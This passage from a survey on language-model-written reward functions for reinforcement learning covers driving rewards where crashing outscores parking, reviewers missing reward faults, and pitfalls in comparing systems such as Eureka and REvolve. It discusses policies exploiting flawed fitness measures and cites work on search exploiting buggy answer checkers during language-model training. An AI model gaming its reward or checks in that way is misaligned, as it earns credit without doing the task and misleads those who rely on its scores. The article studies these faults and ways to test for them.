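*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, examined human-written rewards in 19 publications. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded not only the outcomes that matter but also behavior that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in lane. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

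For nine of the publications, the researchers could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher total than the parked car.

They then calculated how often a car could crash under each function before parking scored higher than driving. In the earlier example, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, so five safe trips balance one crash. If a trip is 10 km long and the crash happens halfway, driving breaks even with parking at one crash every 55 km. Even the strictest of the nine functions scored driving above parking until the crash rate reached about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

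Generated driving rewards can have the same fault. REvolve's functions limit each step's reward to between −1 and 1, so a car that earns the maximum for 499 steps and then crashes still totals about 498. A parked car would have to average about 0.5 per step over 1,000 steps to match that, although standing still goes against the task description.

It is hard to tell whether generated rewards fail more often than human-written ones. In Wang and colleagues' main test, Haiku's first attempts did much worse than the human-written functions on LavaGap and the larger DoorKey grid, and about as well on most other puzzles. But people had already tuned the bonuses in the human-written functions, while Haiku's were first drafts from a short prompt. When given the full description, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to the human result on DoorKey and far exceeded it on KeyCorridor with their first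 attempts. A higher failure rate therefore seems to come more from weak models and poor prompts than from the method.

Rewards tuned by hand and rewards found by automatic search differ more clearly in which faults remain. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and suggest that designers had noticed policies exploiting such loopholes and tuned the reward until they stopped. An automatic search can select a policy that exploits the fitness measure without anyone having watched how it behaves.

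### Does readable code make faults easy to catch?

Researchers often present readability as an advantage of reward code over a score from a neural network. Readability does make some faults easy to find. A reader who asks whether the agent can collect a reward component forever needs only seconds to find the 0.02 for each forward step. But people often don't think to ask such questions. In the study by Booth and colleagues, only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent may return to the same situation repeatedly.

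The closest test of the claim is the study by Muslimani and colleagues, described earlier, in which practitioners chose between reward functions for the same grid world. Without the alignment coefficient, when they had only the numbers in each function and an expert's ranking of recorded runs, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The researchers had picked pairs with typical human mistakes, so an average pair might be easier to judge, but a generated function with several formulas and weights is probably harder.

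We found no study that measured how many known faults people or models catch when they review generated reward code before training, though one may well exist. The critic in the Minecraft system, which missed the swapped weights, reviewed code before training, but its designers measured only how this affected the agent's success.

Reading the reward code is most useful for finding components that the agent can collect repeatedly, and for finding wrong formulas if the reader calculates some values. The Lunar Lander study suggests that reading is less useful for checking weights, because their effect depends on what the policy can achieve. Reading the reward code cannot reveal a wrong fitness measure, because that is in a different program.

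Running the code on chosen cases, as suggested earlier, can catch more than reading it. Comparing a parked car with a crash takes only two invented trips and no training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studies a related problem, bugs in the programs that check answers while a language model is in training. Its experiments used checkers with realistic bugs for mathematics, code and structured tool calls, and automatic search found behaviour that exploited the bugs, earning high reward with few correct answers. The paper recommends fuzzing the checkers before training, which means running them on many automatically generated inputs to find wrong answers that they accept.

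Engineers could test a fitness measure for robots the same way, by scripting a few absurd policies and checking their scores. Testing the backward-hopping robot like this would have exposed the fault in HumanoidBench before any search began.

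## How far the reported results can be compared

The figures in the earlier sections do not show which system is best, because the systems differed in task, language model, judge and amount of training. The table compares some of the main systems. The policies column covers one search on one task and leaves out the repeat runs that researchers used to test the final reward function.

| System | Task | Language model | Judge during search | Final measure | Human-written baseline | Policies trained | Human effort |
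|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 17 simulated robot tasks | GPT-4 | None | Success rate | None | None (uses a planner) | Reward terms and a form for each robot |
| Eureka | 29 simulated robot tasks | GPT-4 | Fitness measure | Same fitness measure | Benchmarks' own rewards | About 45–55, in each of five searches | Fitness measure |
| Text2Reward | 23 simulated robot tasks | GPT-4 | Person, on some tasks | Success rate or a verdict on videos | Benchmarks' own for 17 tasks | 1 per round | Environment summary, up to two rounds of comments |
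| RF-Agent | 17 simulated robot tasks | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Fitness measure | Same fitness measure | Benchmarks' own rewards | Up to 80 or 512 | Fitness measure |
| LEARN-Opt | 5 simulated robot tasks | GPT-4.1 nano | Metrics that a model wrote | Researchers' own measures | Simulator's default rewards | Up to 40 | Description of the system |
| Reward Design Agent | 16 simulated robot tasks | GPT-5 | GPT-5, from images and data | Success rate, ratings by GPT-4.1 | Benchmarks' own rewards | 20 or 40 | Instructions for the humanoid tasks |
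| Auto MC-Reward | Minecraft | GPT-4 | Success rate and a model's analysis | Success rate | None | At least 4 for the diamond search | List of inputs and facts about the game |
| Gran Turismo | Car racing | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | Finishing place, with limits on fouls | GT Sophy's reward | 20 short runs | One comment per round |
| REvolve | City driving | GPT-4 Turbo | People | Fitness measure, people's ratings | One function with 17 sets of weights | 112 | 1,400 comparisons of videos |
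| OGR | Overtaking | GPT-4o | Model that scores videos, success and collision rates | Success rate | One reward, one curriculum | 25 | Decisions on new variables |

The number of policies ranges from one per round to several hundred, and this alone can change a result. Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round on two of their tasks, plugging in a charger and pushing a package. The average success rate was 0.20 with one candidate, 0.51 with two and 1.00 with eight. Comparing Text2Reward with a system that trains eight or sixteen policies per round would therefore partly measure the difference in computing power.

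### Final measures that do not match

A place in a race, an open drawer and a rating of a video have no common scale. Even scores for the same task can be hard to compare. Several papers used Eureka to make the simulated ant run, and all of them scored how fast it went:

| Paper that ran Eureka | Language model | Eureka's ant score |
|---|---|---|
| In-Context Preference Learning | GPT-4 | 10.86 (best of five experiments) |
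| R2E | Qwen3-Max | 6.59 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 5.77 |
| LEARN-Opt | GPT-4.1 nano | 5.55 (average of ten searches) |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 4.87 |

The human-written reward scored 6.75 in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 7.04 in Cardenoso and Caarls's, so these two papers seem to use similar scales. The score of 10.86 is higher than any ant score in either paper, probably because the length of training or the way of measuring speed was different. R2E beat Eureka when both ran under the same conditions, even though R2E's score of 7.26 is much lower than 10.86.

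A single measure can also favour the wrong behaviour. *VLM-RL* (2024), a paper on driving in the simulator CARLA, includes a reward that only penalises collisions. One car trained on it collided in about 1% of episodes, the lowest rate of all the agents, but its average speed was 0.01 km/h and it covered 21 cm per episode. The car trained with the paper's own method collided in 68% of episodes but covered almost 1.8 km per episode.

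In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues ranked each agent's hundred test races by performance and kept only the middle half. This makes the averages steadier, but if an agent drives disastrously in one race out of ten, all of those races could be left out. Somebody choosing a reward for a real car would want to know about such failures.

### Training settings and the effort behind the baseline

Several experiments gave the human-written reward an advantage in training. Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings to get the best results from the expert's reward, then used the same settings for the generated rewards. The Gran Turismo agents used GT Sophy's settings, including its learning rates and discount factor. Changing the discount factor can reverse the ranking of two reward functions, so some generated rewards may have looked worse than they were.

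An automatic search can partly make up for this disadvantage, because it keeps the candidates that suit the settings. A human-written reward stays the same, and may do badly if its author developed it for another algorithm. Lee and colleagues trained every reward with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. Policies trained on the benchmark's own dense rewards succeeded in only 8% of attempts on the humanoid tasks. Hard tasks and weak rewards could explain this, but a poor match with the algorithm may have contributed.

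The baselines also differ in how much work went into them. Experts refined GT Sophy's reward over years, and it has eight components, including one that estimates which car caused a collision and penalises that car by the square of the difference in velocity. Outperforming this reward is a larger achievement than outperforming one that almost never works.

### The best of many tries

The generated reward in a results table is usually the best one found in a search, and sometimes the best from several searches, while the human-written reward is usually a single function. Cardenoso and Caarls ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks and published both the average and the best result. The best run beat the human-written reward on four tasks, but the average across runs was worse than the human-written reward on all five. Whether Eureka appears to beat human experts therefore depends on which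 result is reported.

A headline could accurately report either the best result or the average. The best result is more useful to an engineer who can run ten searches and has a reliable way to pick the best one, while the average is more useful to an engineer who has time for only one search.

Reusing a random seed, which fixes the chance events in training, can produce another misleading gain. Cardenoso and Caarls trained all candidates in each search with the same seed, then tested the final reward functions both with that seed and with four new ones. When LEARN-Opt used a human-written fitness measure, its average ant score was 8.12 with the old seed and 7.01 with the new ones. The human-written reward scored 7.04, so LEARN-Opt's apparent lead disappeared with the new seeds.

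Eureka's results did not show this pattern, as its average ant score was slightly higher with new seeds (5.55 compared with 5.28). Cardenoso and Caarls also point out that a lucky seed does no harm if the aim is one good policy, because the engineer can keep that policy. A lucky seed does matter if the aim is a reward function that others can train with.

Reporting the best of several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, also raises scores. In the Eureka experiments, Ma and colleagues took the highest score from ten checkpoints in each of five runs and averaged the five results. They did the same for every method, but this can still favour unstable training. Suppose one reward function gives a success rate of 0.70 at all ten checkpoints, while another gives rates that swing between 0.20 and 0.80. The second scores higher, 0.80 against 0.70, although the first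 would usually give a better policy if training stopped at a random moment.

### Language to Rewards and Text2Reward in other hands

Experiments in which other researchers rerun a method come closest to a common test. Because the method is not their own, these researchers are not tempted to tune it harder than its rivals, but they often have to change it to fit their experiment.

To compare Eureka with Language to Rewards, Ma and colleagues rebuilt Language to Rewards using terms from the human-written rewards wherever possible, which gave it information that Eureka never received. They ran it five times per task and generated 16 reward functions each time. Eureka still did better overall after its first round, when it had tried the same number of functions. This is fairly good evidence that free-form code has an advantage over Language to Rewards' fixed interface on complex tasks.

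Xie and colleagues adapted the prompt from Language to Rewards for reinforcement learning, because building the physics model its planner needs would have taken a lot of expert work. On the two ManiSkill2 tasks it suited, the adapted prompt matched Text2Reward's first attempts made without an example. Neither comparison includes the original Language to Rewards system with its planner.

The Gran Turismo version of Text2Reward is further from the original, because it is Ma and colleagues' own system with one candidate per round. It used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and a list of the game's data fields instead of an expert's summary of a robot environment. Eight of its ten final agents stayed within the limits on fouls, and one placed better than GT Sophy. The basic loop of code, training and human comments therefore works outside robotics, but the result is weak evidence about Text2Reward's success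 rates on robot tasks.

### Eureka with other language models

More researchers have rerun Eureka than any other system discussed here. The table compares Eureka with the human-written reward in three papers that reran it. For the seven tasks in the RF-Agent paper, the table gives the average human-normalised score, where the human-written reward scores 1, without the cabinet task.

| Rerun by | Language model | Candidates per search | Eureka | Human-written |
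|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, tabletop tasks | GPT-5 | 20 | 0.87 success | 0.74 success |
| Lee and colleagues, humanoid tasks | GPT-5 | 40 | Slightly above 0.42 success | 0.08 success |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 80 | 1.19 | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Cardenoso and Caarls | GPT-4.1 nano | 40 | Worse on all five tasks on average | – |

Eureka did better than the human-written rewards with the stronger models and worse with the small ones. The original experiment generated 400 candidate reward functions per task, while GPT-5 achieved its lead on the tabletop tasks with 20. The papers differ in more than the model, but Gao and colleagues changed only the model between their two sets of runs and found the same pattern. Eureka's main result therefore seems to hold if the language model is good enough.

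Cardenoso and Caarls think another reason Eureka did badly on the cabinet task is that the source code in the prompt did not contain enough information to connect the observations with the goal. They used a version of Eureka that NVIDIA had released for a newer simulator, so the original may not have had this problem.

### REvolve on robots and in another simulator

Gao and colleagues also ran the automatic version of REvolve, which uses no human ratings. They report an average human-normalised score of 0.67 with GPT-4o-mini, but their scores for the seven individual tasks average about 1.06. Without the cabinet task, REvolve scores 0.88 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.11 with GPT-4o, close to Eureka's 0.83 and 1.19. REvolve had a clear lead over Eureka in the original driving test, but not in these robot tasks.

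*VLM-RL* took the best reward function printed in the REvolve paper and trained new policies on it in CARLA, without repeating the search. These policies received a map-like view from above, whereas the original ones drove from camera images. The researchers trained the policies in one town and tested the best checkpoint from each of three training runs on ten routes there.

REvolve's function had a success rate of 83%, compared with 93% for the paper's own method. The best human-written reward, from a system called ChatScene, reached 73%. *VLM-RL* also tested these policies in four unfamiliar towns:

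| Town | REvolve's reward | ChatScene's human-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (used for training) | 83% | 73% |
| Town 1 | 72% | 67% |
| Town 3 | 53% | 77% |
| Town 4 | 40% | 70% |
| Town 5 | 53% | 73% |

The generated reward scored higher than the human-written one in the training town, but it averaged 55% over the other four towns, compared with 72% for the human-written one. The lead in the training town is uncertain because REvolve's three runs had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The gap in Town 4 is more convincing, since the standard deviation there was 8 points for both rewards. If the search evaluates driving in only one town, it may select a reward function that suits that town, but three runs per reward are too few to confirm this explanation.

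REvolve's reward function targeted speeds of 32 to 38 km/h in the original simulator. In CARLA, cars trained with it averaged 18 km/h, about as fast as those trained with the other successful rewards. The researchers may have changed the target speed, in which case the CARLA test did not use exactly the same function.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, also list a success rate of 83% for REvolve in the same town. This figure was probably taken from *VLM-RL*, so it is not a second confirmation. Apart from rounding, the averages for all 14 comparison agents match those in *VLM-RL*, as do all but one of the standard deviations. Independent training runs would almost never produce such a match. Wasif and colleagues write that all the comparison methods share their network designs and settings, but their agent receives the next 10 points on the route, while the agents in *VLM-RL*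 received 15. The older figures therefore cannot show how well REvolve's reward would work in the newer setup, where DriveMind reached 97%.

### What the language models may have seen

Eureka's benchmarks were probably too recent for much of them to be in the original GPT-4's training data, but researchers have since used the same tasks with much newer models. The benchmarks' reward functions are public, and Ma and colleagues promised to publish the ones that Eureka generated. A recent model's training data may therefore include good reward functions for these tasks as well as the tasks themselves.

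Remembering a task's human-written reward could help a language model a lot. Eureka did better on every task tested when it started from the human-written reward, and a model that recalled that reward would have much the same advantage. This probably affects comparisons between search methods less, because most of them give each method the same language model.

There is some evidence that the models did not simply copy existing rewards. In Gran Turismo, the generated rewards still differed noticeably from GT Sophy's after Ma and colleagues had adjusted the weights to make them as similar as possible. A reward's similarity to Sophy's was also only weakly correlated with the agent's finishing place (−0.18). The existing ant and humanoid rewards appeared years before GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but the rewards Eureka generated with either model did worse than them on average on these two tasks.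 Small models may remember less, so this result is weaker evidence about GPT-5.

New tasks are a better safeguard against recall of published answers. Gao and colleagues invented two for the ant, Xie and colleagues asked for six movements that had no expert-written reward, and the Gran Turismo system produced agents that drift or race in reverse. All three methods worked on these tasks, so they do not depend entirely on a published answer. But these tests cannot measure how much recall helps on familiar tasks, which most comparisons with human experts use.

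A more direct test would run the same search twice on a familiar task, once with the original code and once with new names for the variables and the environment. If the model relied on memory, its results should get worse with the new names. Renaming can make code harder to understand, so the new names would have to be as clear as the originals. Asking the model to fill in the missing reward function from memory would take less work and would at least detect word-for-word recall.

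### A shared benchmark

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers the closest thing to a shared benchmark for writing rewards. Its program includes 14 published methods, two in simplified form, and researchers can run them with the same language model, tasks and training budget. This removes many of the differences shown in the first table of this section.

Comparing methods in a common program still requires a trustworthy final measure. Benchmark scores matched human judgements much better on Meta-World than on HumanoidBench, so a ranking of methods on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks is more trustworthy than one on HumanoidBench's humanoid tasks, even if every method used the same model and number of training runs.
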